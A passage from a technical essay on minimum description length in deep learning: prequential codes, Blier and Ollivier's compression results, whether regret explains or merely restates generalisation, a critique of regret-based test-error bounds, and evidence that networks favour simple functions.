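4. Both parties train again on all 20 labelled pictures and use the new network for the next 20 labels. They keep doubling in this way until they have trained on 40,960 pictures, and the resulting network encodes the last 9,040 labels.

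With K possible labels, n pictures, and retraining after t₁, t₂, … pictures, the codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Σᵢ −log₂ pₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here pₛ is the network trained on the first tₛ pictures, and the inner sum covers the pictures xᵢ and labels yᵢ from number tₛ + 1 up to the next retraining, or up to n after the last one. So the network that encodes each label has not been trained on it. The message is short only if the learner predicts new labels well, both after training on 1,000 pictures and after training on 40,000.

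The doubling schedule saves computation. An exact prequential code would retrain the network after every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, which means 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10 instead of 13. Retraining less often makes the message somewhat longer, because label 40,000, for instance, is encoded by a network trained on only 20,480 pictures. Once the last label has arrived, the receiver can train a final network on the whole dataset without any further bits.

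Training normally uses randomness to set the initial weights, order the examples, and apply techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The sender and receiver must make identical random choices, so they agree on a seed for their random-number generators before they start. The learner also needs an explicit stopping rule, and both computers must produce exactly the same arithmetic results, because even a slight difference between the receiver's probabilities and the sender's could make the rest of the message unreadable.

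The receiver rebuilds the weights by running the learner, and cannot decode anything beyond the first block without it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) therefore treats the codelength as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm, so the same labels have a different codelength under a different learner.

### Ten tosses of a coin

A coin makes the procedure simple enough to work through by hand. The learner is Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of

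(h + 1) / (n + 2)

of landing heads. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that this rule follows from treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start.

Suppose the coin lands heads nine times and then tails. The rule gives the nine heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10, which multiply to 1/10. It gives the final tail a probability of 1/11. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of 1/110, and its codelength is log₂ 110, or 6.78 bits. The codelength is the same wherever the tail falls in the sequence.

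| Code | Bits for nine heads and one tail |
|---|---|
| Uniform code | 10 |
| Laplace's rule, updated after every toss | 6.78 |
| Best coin in hindsight (90% heads) | 4.69 |

The regret, which is the difference between the last two rows, is 2.09 bits. The receiver does not know at the start that the coin favours heads, so the code assigns poor probabilities to the early tosses. The message does not include the coin's bias, but the receiver can estimate it by the end.

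A two-part message also takes 6.78 bits. The sender could first transmit the number of heads, which has 11 possible values and takes 3.46 bits, and then the position of the single tail, which takes 3.32 bits.

Grünwald gives a formula for the smallest regret that any code can guarantee, whatever the sequence. For ten coin tosses, that bound is 2.22 bits. Laplace's rule has slightly lower regret than this on this sequence but higher regret on others, such as 3.46 bits on ten heads in a row.

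The added 1 and 2 in Laplace's rule keep it from giving either outcome a probability of zero. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) describes a code that always predicts with whichever parameters best fit the data so far. For a coin, this means predicting with the observed frequencies. If the first flip is heads, the code gives tails a probability of zero, so the first tail would take infinitely many bits to encode. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem when they have seen only a few examples.

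The 6.78 bits do not include a description of Laplace's rule. Writing the rule in any ordinary programming language takes far more than the 3.22 bits it saves here, so a receiver who did not already have the rule would be better off with the plain list of tosses. With more data, sending a program for the rule can shorten the total message considerably. Laplace applied the rule to the sun, which he assumed had risen 1,826,213 times. That record takes 20.8 bits under the rule, compared with 1.8 million under the uniform code.

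### Blier and Ollivier's measurements

In 2018 Blier and Ollivier computed the prequential codelength for ordinary image networks and compared it with the codelengths of codes that send the weights. Their results are the original evidence for the claim that deep networks compress their data.

| Code | MNIST labels (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
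| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Raw 32-bit weights\* | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed networks\* | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace\* | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

\* Weights only, without the corrections to the labels.

Blier and Ollivier report inconsistent figures for the variational code. For MNIST, their main table gives 22.2 kbits and 98.2% accuracy, but their text and a second table give 24.1 kbits and 95.5%. They also give two accuracies for CIFAR-10, 66.5% and 61.6%. The comparison has the same result with either set of figures.

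The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. On average, a code cannot save more than the information the images carry about their labels, so the saving of 2.4 bits per label on CIFAR-10 is also an estimated lower bound on that information.

The classical theory of MDL gave no reason to expect such a large difference between the codes. For a model with d parameters that meets certain strong conditions, including that the data really come from the model, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all exceed the unavoidable noise in the labels by roughly

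(d / 2) log₂ n

bits when the number of examples n is large. The CIFAR-10 network in the second row of the table has about 13 million weights. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives nearly 8 bits per weight, or over 100 Mbits, which is more than 2,000 times the prequential codelength that Blier and Ollivier measured. Deep networks do not satisfy the formula's conditions, and their number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how briefly one can describe what they have learned.

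The variational code's poor performance is stranger, because training with it directly minimises the description length. It still gives messages about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and over five times as long on MNIST. The networks with the shortest variational codelengths were also small and rather inaccurate. Blier and Ollivier list several possible causes. The optimisation may have stopped short of the best solution, or independent bell curves may be too simple to describe which combinations of weights work well. The exact Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates, may also be longer than the prequential one.

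They had tried several choices of the agreed curve P and got similar results, so they doubted that the choice mattered much. He and Lin found that it did matter in a different task, encoding the MNIST images themselves, one digit class after another. Their Bayesian code did well only when the standard deviation of P was close to 0.1, and it did best with no penalty for straying from P at all. The two experiments differ too much to settle the question, but both make it risky to conclude that a network is complicated because one code for its weights fails. Every codelength in the table is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so a better code may exist.

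### Random labels do not compress

A code that counts every bit needed to recover the labels should not compress random labels. Blier and Ollivier tested this by using the variational code to train a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, which can memorise random MNIST labels under ordinary training. On the true labels, the description length fell well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. On random labels, the description length settled at that of the uniform code and the information in the weights fell to zero, because memorising the labels would have added more bits to the weights than it saved in correcting the network's predictions.

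No other method could have done much better, by the same counting argument as for coin tosses. There are Kⁿ possible sequences of labels for n pictures and K classes, and too few short programs to produce many of them. If the labels are random, the probability is below 2^(−δ) that they are the output of any program shorter than

n log₂ K − δ − 1

bits. For the 60,000 labels of MNIST, n log₂ K is 199,316 bits, so the chance that any program shorter than 199,295 bits produces them is less than one in a million.

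The argument covers all programs in a fixed language, including those that contain a learner and run it. It therefore applies to every architecture and optimiser, but only if the learner's program counts towards the total length. A sender who tries a million random seeds on random labels and keeps the one that gives the shortest message might save as much as 20 bits. But it takes 20 bits to tell the receiver which seed to use, so the total is no shorter.

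### Slow starts and switching

Large networks use too many bits on the first labels in a prequential message. A network trained on 10 pictures fits them perfectly, then makes confident predictions about the next 10, many of them wrong. A confident mistake can easily take three times as many bits as the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network had 13 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. It needed about 1,000 pictures before it encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, and about 5,000 before its whole message was shorter than the uniform code's. Statisticians call this the catch-up phenomenon.

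One remedy is to switch between models. For each block of labels, the sender finds which of several models gives the shortest code, tells the receiver, and uses that model for the block. Blier and Ollivier let the sender choose between the uniform code, a small convolutional network, and the large network trained in two different ways. Naming one of these four options takes 2 bits per block, or fewer than 30 bits in total. Switching shortened the code for CIFAR-10 from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits, and the code for MNIST only from 4.10 to 4.05 kbits.

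Switching between stages of training works almost as well. The sender trains only the large network and, for each block, announces how many passes through the data to make, up to ten. With few examples, it is best to stop early, before the network becomes overconfident. This method gave 34.9 kbits on CIFAR-10.

*Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) objects that such a figure is specific to one pattern of switching and does not measure a class of models. This matters when comparing architectures, because several models together produced the codelength of 34.6 kbits. The message is still valid, since the receiver can decode it, but anyone quoting the figure needs to count the four models and the switching procedure as part of the learner.

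Another remedy, called calibration, limits the damage from a large network's overconfidence without making the network smaller. It multiplies all the network's scores by a single number before they are turned into probabilities, and a smaller multiplier gives more cautious predictions. In the earlier, block-by-block version, the learner sets aside a tenth of the labels received so far and adjusts the multiplier to fit them.

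### Shorter codes since 2018

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced the separate training runs with one continuous run. The learner uses each small batch of new pictures first to measure the log loss, then to adjust the multiplier, and finally to train the network. Between new batches, it also trains the network on old examples. To choose them, it keeps several reading positions in the data, each of which moves forward in order and occasionally jumps back to the start. If the chance of a jump is 1 in t after t examples, old examples come up about equally often.

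Converted from nats to kbits, their best results compare with earlier ones as follows.

| Dataset | Uniform code | Earlier result | Bornschein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.10 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 (34.6 with switching) | 31.9 |
| ImageNet | 12,800 | 4,790 | 2,780 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large compared with Blier and Ollivier's plain prequential code, but modest compared with their switching code.

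Much of the reduction in code length came from details of the learner. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the same basic architecture gave a code length of 46.7 kbits without the new techniques. Rescaling each filter's weights to a standard size reduced this to 38.1 kbits, and adding calibration and a change to the training targets reduced it to 33.6 kbits. Blier and Ollivier had similarly found that their large network gave a shorter code when trained with altered copies of the pictures and a method of normalising the signals between layers.

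In the new experiments on ImageNet, a network with 101 layers predicted better than smaller ones from the beginning of the sequence. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, narrowing a network made its predictions worse throughout. This suggests that the slow start Blier and Ollivier observed came more from how they trained large networks on few examples than from the number of weights.

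With the largest computing budgets on CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch gave shorter codes than the continuous method, probably because a network already trained on part of the data tends to end up worse than one that sees all of it from the start. Bornschein and colleagues also found that their networks often did slightly worse on test data than conventionally trained ones, so the learner that gives the shortest code does not always give the best final network. On CIFAR-100, one architecture mislabelled 30.3% of test pictures after sequential training and 28.3% after conventional training.

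Another of their experiments shows that the early part of the message can contain information that a final test misses. They superimposed three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each picture with the red digit. After training on 100,000 of these pictures, networks that saw all three colours did about as well on held-out data as a network that saw only red. But under the prequential code, the red-only network's message was more than 400 bits shorter. Most of that difference built up over the first 2,000 pictures, while the other networks were still learning to ignore green and blue.

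The prequential code is less useful for describing a language model alone, because the message also contains the text. Even a perfect model cannot predict every word, and the unpredictable part adds bits for as long as training continues. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, and the prequential messages were longer than the raw 32-bit weights. The problem is slight for image labels, because a trained network leaves almost no uncertainty about the labels it has trained on.

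### What these totals leave out

The prequential totals above exclude the program for the learner. Blier and Ollivier assume that sender and receiver have agreed on the architecture and training procedure. They note that the sender can transmit the optimiser's settings first, and that "the cost of sending a few numbers is small". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise omits what it calls small constant overheads for the initial weights, architecture and training algorithm.

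Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, write out the full sum:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(D | M) is the prequential codelength of the data, and M is the entire program that builds and trains the network. They then drop L(M) because the methods they compare differ by only a few lines of code, but they say it should count when comparing very different kinds of learner.

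Some of the comparisons in Blier and Ollivier's table are of that kind. To use the raw weights, the receiver needs only a program that can run a network, but to use the prequential code, the receiver also needs one that can train it. On CIFAR-10 the gap between the two codes is so wide that counting the training program could hardly change their order. The comparison between the prequential and uniform codes is less secure on MNIST, where the prequential message is only 4,100 bits, or 513 bytes, and even a compact training program could easily be longer.

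Blier and Ollivier took their best CIFAR-10 network, including its training method, from a 2015 blog post, "92.45% on CIFAR-10 in Torch", whose author had already worked with the CIFAR-10 labels. The receiver may therefore have had some information about what suits that dataset, as part of the agreed learner, before the sender transmitted any bits.

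## Whether the prequential code explains generalisation or restates it

Blier and Ollivier's best network compressed the CIFAR-10 labels from 166 to 45.3 kbits and classified 93.3% of the test images correctly. The 45.3 kbits are the sum of the network's prediction losses on labels it had not yet trained on, so it may be circular to say that the network predicts well because it compresses well.

### The circularity objection

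The objection has four steps.

1. Each term of the prequential code is the log loss on a label that the network has not yet trained on.
2. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the next example is no different from a test example. The expected loss on label k + 1 is therefore the learner's expected test loss after training on k examples. Call this g(k).
3. The expected codelength of n labels is then g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n − 1). A plot of g(k) against k is the learning curve, and the codelength is the area under it.
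4. A short code therefore consists of low test loss, added up over all sizes of training set. It cannot also be the cause of low test loss.

If the learner retrains only after each block, the sum uses the test loss at the latest retraining, but the argument is the same.

The arithmetic linking the prequential code to generalisation is undisputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) relates the code to the area under the learning curve, and Blier and Ollivier write that the code's efficiency is "directly due to the generalization ability of the model at each time".

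But two learning curves with the same area under them can end at different heights. Suppose one learner uses 1 bit per label on the first 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels and 0.05 bits on each of the rest. Another uses 1 bit per label on the first 200 and about 0.13 bits on each of the rest. Both codes come to about 1,450 bits, but the second learner's final loss is about two and a half times the first's. If extra data never makes a learner worse, its final test loss is at most its average loss over the whole message, which is 0.91 bits per label for Blier and Ollivier's network. That inference is sound, but it predicts later performance from earlier performance without using simplicity.

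### What the code adds to a test score

Blier and Ollivier present their result as showing that networks which generalise well also compress well. An MDL explanation of generalisation needs the reverse.

The direction they did show still has some content. Anyone who has the pictures, the learner and the message can reproduce the labels, so apart from a small constant

K(labels | pictures) ≤ L + K(A)

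Here L is the prequential codelength, and the left side is the length of the shortest program that prints the labels when given the pictures. One learner's success therefore puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest program of any kind. The bound holds for the actual labels in whatever order they came, and it doesn't assume they were drawn independently. It also explains why no learner with a short program can predict random labels well at every training size, since random labels almost never have a short description.

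The reverse can fail badly, because a short description only helps a learner that can find it or something close to it. For example, someone could produce 50,000 labels with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into digits that look random. The program and seed might take only a few thousand bits, but a network would almost certainly fail to discover the generator and would need about 166 kbits or more to encode the same labels.

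The code also needs no separate test set. Every label after the first block is used first to test the network and then to train it, which helps when data are scarce. But the code still measures performance on unseen labels, so this advantage does not answer the objection.

### Regret as the information in the weights

A more ambitious reply concerns the regret, which is the difference in length between the full prequential message and the shorter code under the final network. A receiver who already has the trained weights can decode the shorter code, but one who lacks them needs the full message. Blier and Ollivier therefore interpret the regret as the amount of information the weights contain about the data.

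Regret differs between the two runs of the random-label experiment. A network that memorises the random CIFAR-10 labels has a final training loss near zero, so its regret is about equal to the length of its prequential message, which is almost certainly at least about 166 kbits. On the true labels, the regret of Blier and Ollivier's network is at most 45.3 kbits.

Finzi and colleagues give a fuller argument for treating regret as a model's complexity. For a dataset D and a trained model h, the shortest program for both satisfies, up to a small term,

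K(D, h) = K(h) + K(D | h)

The prequential message lets the receiver rebuild both the data and the model, so its length is an upper bound on K(D, h). The final model's total log loss is an estimate of K(D | h). Subtracting this loss from the message length gives the regret, which is an estimate of K(h).

This estimate could understate K(h), because it subtracts the log loss, which is an upper limit on K(D | h). A guaranteed upper limit on K(h) would require subtracting a lower limit on K(D | h) instead. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and Qiu and colleagues call the result a "non-rigorous estimate", since no receiver could decode a model from a message of that length. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the estimate was at least not too small. Their requential code, which does allow decoding in principle, described student models of similar accuracy in far fewer bits than the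 regret. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a reason to expect this. Regret approximates a requential code with a teacher that never changes, and a teacher that stays close to the student as it learns should need fewer bits.

Even if the estimate is accurate, it comes from the learning curve. Suppose the loss after k tokens is

E + B × k^(−β)

where E is the loss that no amount of data removes. The regret over D tokens is then about

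B × (β / (1 − β)) × D^(1 − β)

With β = 0.37, a value from published fits to language models, ten times as much data gives only about 4.3 times as much regret. Finzi and colleagues also measured the regret of the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The regret grew roughly as the square root of model size, with data growing in proportion to model size. Over that range, it was larger than the size of the models after their weights were rounded, but if the trend continues, it would become smaller at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

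Larger models appear to absorb fewer bits per token, and a bound based on this figure would tighten as models grow. But the figure is small because the loss falls early and then flattens, which is the behaviour that needs explaining. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

Defining "simple" through prequential coding also makes the explanation circular. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) connects prequential coding to the intuition that simpler models generalise sooner from limited data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses prequential coding to estimate how complex a function is. If regret is the measure of complexity, a simple model is by definition one whose loss drops quickly to its final level. The simplicity of the model a network learned then doesn't explain why the network needed few examples.

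### Memorised noise

Regret mixes what a network has learned with what it has merely memorised. If the labels contain h bits of unavoidable noise each, the expected regret per label is the sum of two parts:

(average loss on unseen labels − h) + (h − final training loss)

The first part is the loss the learner incurred because it had not yet learned the pattern. The second part is the noise that the final network reproduces. If the network memorises every label, the second part is h bits, none of which helps on new data.

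Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, call this a "fundamental defect" of regret. They instead encode k examples that were not in the training data prequentially twice, starting once from the untrained network and once from the trained one, and take the difference in codelength. Memorised noise does not shorten the second encoding, so it adds nothing to the measure.

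With k = 1, however, the expected difference is just the fall in validation loss during training, so the repaired measure of information is an ordinary measure of generalisation. With the 5,000 or 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues normally used, the measure compares two learning curves on new data.

One of their experiments avoids this circularity. They generated text from random tables of which word may follow which, and controlled how much there was to learn by changing the number of word pairs. Across language models trained on this text, their measure rose roughly in line with the known amount of information, with a correlation of about 0.98. This supports the measure as an estimate of what a network has learned, but does not explain how the network was able to learn it.

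### A theorem about regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues try to turn the idea that regret counts the bits in the weights into a theorem. They hold the training pictures fixed, imagine drawing labels for them from the true label distribution, and run the learner on the result. Repeating this would produce a distribution T over final weights θ. Weights with probability T(θ) have a codelength of −log₂ T(θ), and this is the description length that the theorem concerns. For a learner with all its random choices fixed in advance,

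expected regret ≥ expected value of −log₂ T(θ)

If training is random, the right side includes only the information in the weights about the labels. The bits-back argument accounts for the rest of the information in the weights.

The theorem has a condition:

Q(labels | θ) ≥ T(labels | θ)

Q is the joint probability that the final network assigns to its training labels. T(labels | θ) is the probability that these were the training labels, given that training on these pictures ended at the weights θ. The condition can hold when the network fits its labels closely but many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails when the network underfits, because Q is then small. It also fails under strong memorisation, when the labels can be almost fully inferred from the weights and T(labels | θ) is close to one. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because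 T has no usable formula.

The proof is short. For a learner without randomness, Bayes' rule gives

−log₂ T(θ) = log₂ T(labels | θ) − log₂ P(labels)

where P is the true distribution of labels for these pictures. Regret is log₂ Q(labels | θ) minus the logarithm of the probability that the prequential code gave the labels. The condition lets one replace Q with T(labels | θ), and on average the prequential code cannot give the labels a higher log probability than P does. The inequality follows.

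A difficulty with the theorem is that T already contains the true relation between pictures and labels. With the pictures and the learner's random choices fixed, the weights depend only on the labels, so their description length cannot exceed, on average, the uncertainty about the labels that remains given the pictures and the true distribution. If every picture has exactly one correct label, only one set of labels is possible, so training can produce only one set of weights, which takes zero bits to describe. This holds for any deterministic learner, however large its network and however badly it predicts new pictures. If the labels are random instead, the description can take up to 166 kbits.

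The description length in the theorem therefore measures how much label noise the weights have absorbed. It excludes the rule for distinguishing frogs from trucks, because a receiver would already need to know that rule to use a code based on T. With clean labels, the condition also cannot be met in practice. T(labels | θ) is then exactly one, so the network would have to give its training labels a probability of one, which the standard output layer never quite does.

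### Why the correlation is unsurprising

Yang and colleagues tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap. They trained 540 networks of three depths on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, random seed and weight decay strength. Each network had its own sample of 15,000 training images, divided into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. They reported correlations for the networks with a training accuracy above 85%. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation.

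| Quantity | Correlation with gap in log loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best rival (information in the weights plus information in a layer's activity) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Estimated information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The figures for the rivals come from an earlier study with the same grid of settings. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 pictures and again found correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a codelength. All three were small and trained with very strong weight decay. They fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, so they do not meet the theorem's condition.

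To see why regret does so well, compare what it measures with what it is supposed to predict, both per label:

regret = average loss on unseen blocks − final training loss

gap in log loss = loss on the test set − final training loss

Regret and the generalisation gap both subtract the final training loss. When that loss is near zero, regret is almost exactly the summed loss on unseen blocks. The two then differ only in which unseen pictures they use and how much training the model has had before it is tested on them.

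Even that difference is small for many of the labels. The first CIFAR-10 block has 100 pictures, and each later block extends the training set by about 14%. The last six blocks therefore contain just over half of the labels, and the networks that encode them were trained on 46% to 88% of the data. Each network also starts from the weights of the previous one. Much of the regret is the held-out loss of slightly less trained versions of the final network, so it would be surprising if regret did not track the gap.

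The regret needs no separate test set because the training data serve as one. After the first 100 of the 15,000 labels, a network encodes each label before being trained on it. The estimate of information in the weights doesn't use predictions on unseen labels, so its 0.25 is a poor standard of comparison. A better one would be the gap measured on a held-out tenth of the training data, but none of the six rival measures uses held-out data. The correlation shows that regret is a good indicator of generalisation, but it isn't evidence that regret works by measuring the weights' description length.

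### Checking the bound

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors from the regret, using Blum and Langford's theorem about messages that label both the training and the test examples. A short calculation shows that the bound never excludes any possible number of test errors.

Suppose there are m training examples and n test examples, and a network makes a errors in training and b on the test. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of N. Blum and Langford's theorem uses the probability that, if a + b errors fall at random among all m + n examples, at least b of them land in the test set. Yang and colleagues write this as Bucket(m, n, a, b). The bound permits any b for which this probability is at least as large as a threshold, and their threshold is

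δ / (2 × C(m + n, n)) × 2^(−2R/δ)

where R is the expected regret and δ is the accepted risk of failure.

Now let the network get every test example wrong, so that b = n. There are C(m + n, a + n) ways to place the errors. In C(m, a) of them the errors cover the whole test set and the other a fall in the training set. The probability is therefore

Bucket(m, n, a, n) = C(m, a) / C(m + n, a + n) = C(a + n, n) / C(m + n, n)

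The numerator on the right is at least 1, so the probability is at least 1 / C(m + n, n). The threshold is always less than half of this minimum, because δ is less than 1 and Yang and colleagues assume that R is never negative. The bound therefore allows 100% test error for any learner and dataset, even when the regret is zero.

For example, with three training examples and two test examples, there are 10 ways to choose the test set. If the learner makes no training errors and two test errors, the chance that both errors fall in the test set is 1/10. With zero regret and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. Since 0.1 is larger than 0.0025, the bound permits two test errors out of two.

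The problem is that the code for the weights depends on which pictures were in the training set, so the proof has to add the bits that name the split between training and test data. Naming the split takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. But no division of errors between the two sets, however lopsided, has a probability below one in 2^39,000, so the bits needed to name the split cancel any evidence that a lopsided division could provide.

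The bound would still be vacuous without that term, because the proof also multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at δ = 0.05. For a network with no training errors, the bound would rule out 100% test error only if the regret were below about 975 bits. The shortest CIFAR-10 code in the previous section is 31,900 bits long.

Yang and colleagues' companion theorem for randomised training has the same fault. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the error rate on the training set and the error rate on all the examples together. With the same 60,000 pictures, a network with no training errors and 100% test errors has a divergence of 0.26 bits. The theorem allows at least 0.78 bits even with zero regret, so it does not rule out such a network. Neither theorem therefore gives a reason to expect good predictions from low regret.

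### What a non-circular explanation would need

An explanation of generalisation has to start from something we can establish without observing how the learner predicts new labels. A valid description of the final weights qualifies, because its length is not a sum of losses on unseen examples, and the Occam bound turns that length into a limit on error. Qiu and colleagues' requential code provides such a description. This approach still doesn't explain why training arrives at weights with a short description.

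Description length does explain the performance of Solomonoff's universal mixture. The mixture's total expected loss is at most the length of the source's program plus the unavoidable noise, and calculating this bound doesn't require observing the mixture's predictions. When the examples are independent, the total expected loss is also the area under the mixture's learning curve, by the third step of the circularity objection. The curve must therefore fall quickly if the source's program is short.

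A similar result for a neural network would show that, for any rule the network might learn,

expected codelength under learner A ≤ C(rule, A) + expected log loss of the rule

where C(rule, A) is a number of bits that depends on the rule and the learner but not on how well the learner turned out to predict. Bushnaq proved a result of this form for the average over all settings of a network's weights, but it does not cover gradient descent. One would also have to show that the labels in question follow, at least roughly, a rule for which C is small. Experiments can test parts of this without a theorem. For example, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* estimates the description lengths of several competing rules and checks whether they predict which one a network will use at each training-set size.

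Even such an inequality could be misleading if C is small only because someone built the answer into the learner. A learner whose program already contains the labelling rule predicts every label correctly from the start, so its learning curve is flat at zero, and its codelength and regret are also zero. The bits that describe the rule are in K(A), which none of these measures includes.

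## Whether gradient descent favours short descriptions

A network that can express any function can fit its training labels in many ways. If 64 yes-or-no labels are held back for testing, there are 2^64 ways to fill them in, and almost all of them are about as accurate as guessing. A popular explanation of generalisation is that training tends to pick simple functions among those that fit. This supports the minimum description length account only if "simple" means something like "has a short description" and the tendency exists in networks that people actually train.

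### Simple functions take up more weight space

Many settings of a network's weights give the same function. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 4 bits each, and one function requires fixing only 100 of them, 50 to compute the answer and 50 set to zero to cut off everything else. The other 900 can take any value, so at least 2^(−400) of all possible weight settings compute this function. If a second function requires an exact value for every weight, only 2^(−4,000) of the settings compute it. Weights drawn at random are therefore far more likely to compute the first function.

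If P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights give the function f, then −log₂ P(f) is a codelength, because these probabilities add up to one. A function with a large share of weight space therefore has, by definition, a short description in this code, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. The volume argument includes the further claim that the same functions are simple by measures unrelated to networks.

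There is a fair amount of evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before gradient descent begins. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that even simple architectures with random weights strongly favour some functions over others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises results in which P(f), the probability that random weights produce a function f, varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the complexity of f rises.

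Such a preference would be enough for good predictions even without an optimiser. Consider a learner that draws random weights until the network labels all m training examples correctly. Suppose the networks that are right on every input take up a share 2^(−C) of weight space. A network with an error above ε fits all the examples with probability below e^(−εm), so the bad networks that fit take up, on average over training sets, less than e^(−εm) of the space. The chance that the learner stops at a bad network is therefore at most

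2^C × e^(−εm)

Setting this equal to δ gives an error of (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m, which is the Occam bound with C in place of the length of the rule. The subtitle of *Deep lifts* (2026) describes generalisation "even with the dumbest optimizer". The paper credits Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) with showing that randomly sampled networks generalise when the labels have no noise, and it studies deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels.

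Nobody could use this learner, since with C = 1,000 it might need about 2^1,000 draws. Gradient descent takes thousands of steps instead, and it might be biased towards different solutions.

### Weakening the preference

To show that the preference for simple functions causes good predictions, researchers have to change that preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it in networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, by drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve.

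The task was to learn functions from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, Mingard and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs in order and measured how well the string compressed with a Lempel–Ziv method, which exploits repeated stretches. They then drew 100 million sets of random weights for a ten-layer network. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the functions were spread almost evenly over all complexity levels. When it was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most draws produced complex ones because there are so many more of them.

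Next, they trained both versions 1,000 times on 64 of the inputs, stopping as soon as the network got all 64 right, and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the version with the weaker preference did significantly worse. It usually settled on functions more complex than the target, whereas the other version usually settled on simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

It may seem odd that a preference of 10^25 to one can be too weak. A rough calculation shows why. Let P(f) be proportional to 2^(−αK), where K is the complexity of f and α is the strength of the preference. About 2^K functions have complexity K, and a fraction 2^(−m) of them fit m training labels by luck. Together, these lucky functions have a weight of

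2^((1 − α)K − m)

while a target of complexity 20 has a weight of 2^(−20α). Adding up the lucky functions at every complexity up to 128 gives the number of labels at which the target starts to outweigh them.

| Strength of the preference (α) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 27 |
| 0.5 | about 76 |
| 0 (no preference) | all 128 |

With 64 labels, full strength is enough but half strength is not. Mingard and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are close to α = 1, where the probability of each function falls as fast as the number of functions grows.

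A preference for simple functions is also consistent with the random-label experiment. The learner has the same preference whether the labels are true or random, but no simple function fits random labels, so the network ends up with a complex one.

Widening the initial weights might also harm training in some other way. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using no information about the optimiser, only the untrained network's preference and how well functions of each complexity can match the data. The predictions captured the main trends for both versions at several training set sizes, so the Boolean experiment is unusually good evidence that the preference itself matters. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures also got worse as the initial weights became wider, but this evidence is weaker because these systems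 were too large for the same prediction.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The prediction worked because gradient descent seems to return functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had tested this directly. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.)

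Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers a million times, from different initial weights, to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST pictures. Each time, they recorded the network's answers on the same 100 test pictures. For comparison, they needed the answers of random networks that happen to fit the training data. They could not sample such networks directly, so they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the behaviour of very wide random networks.

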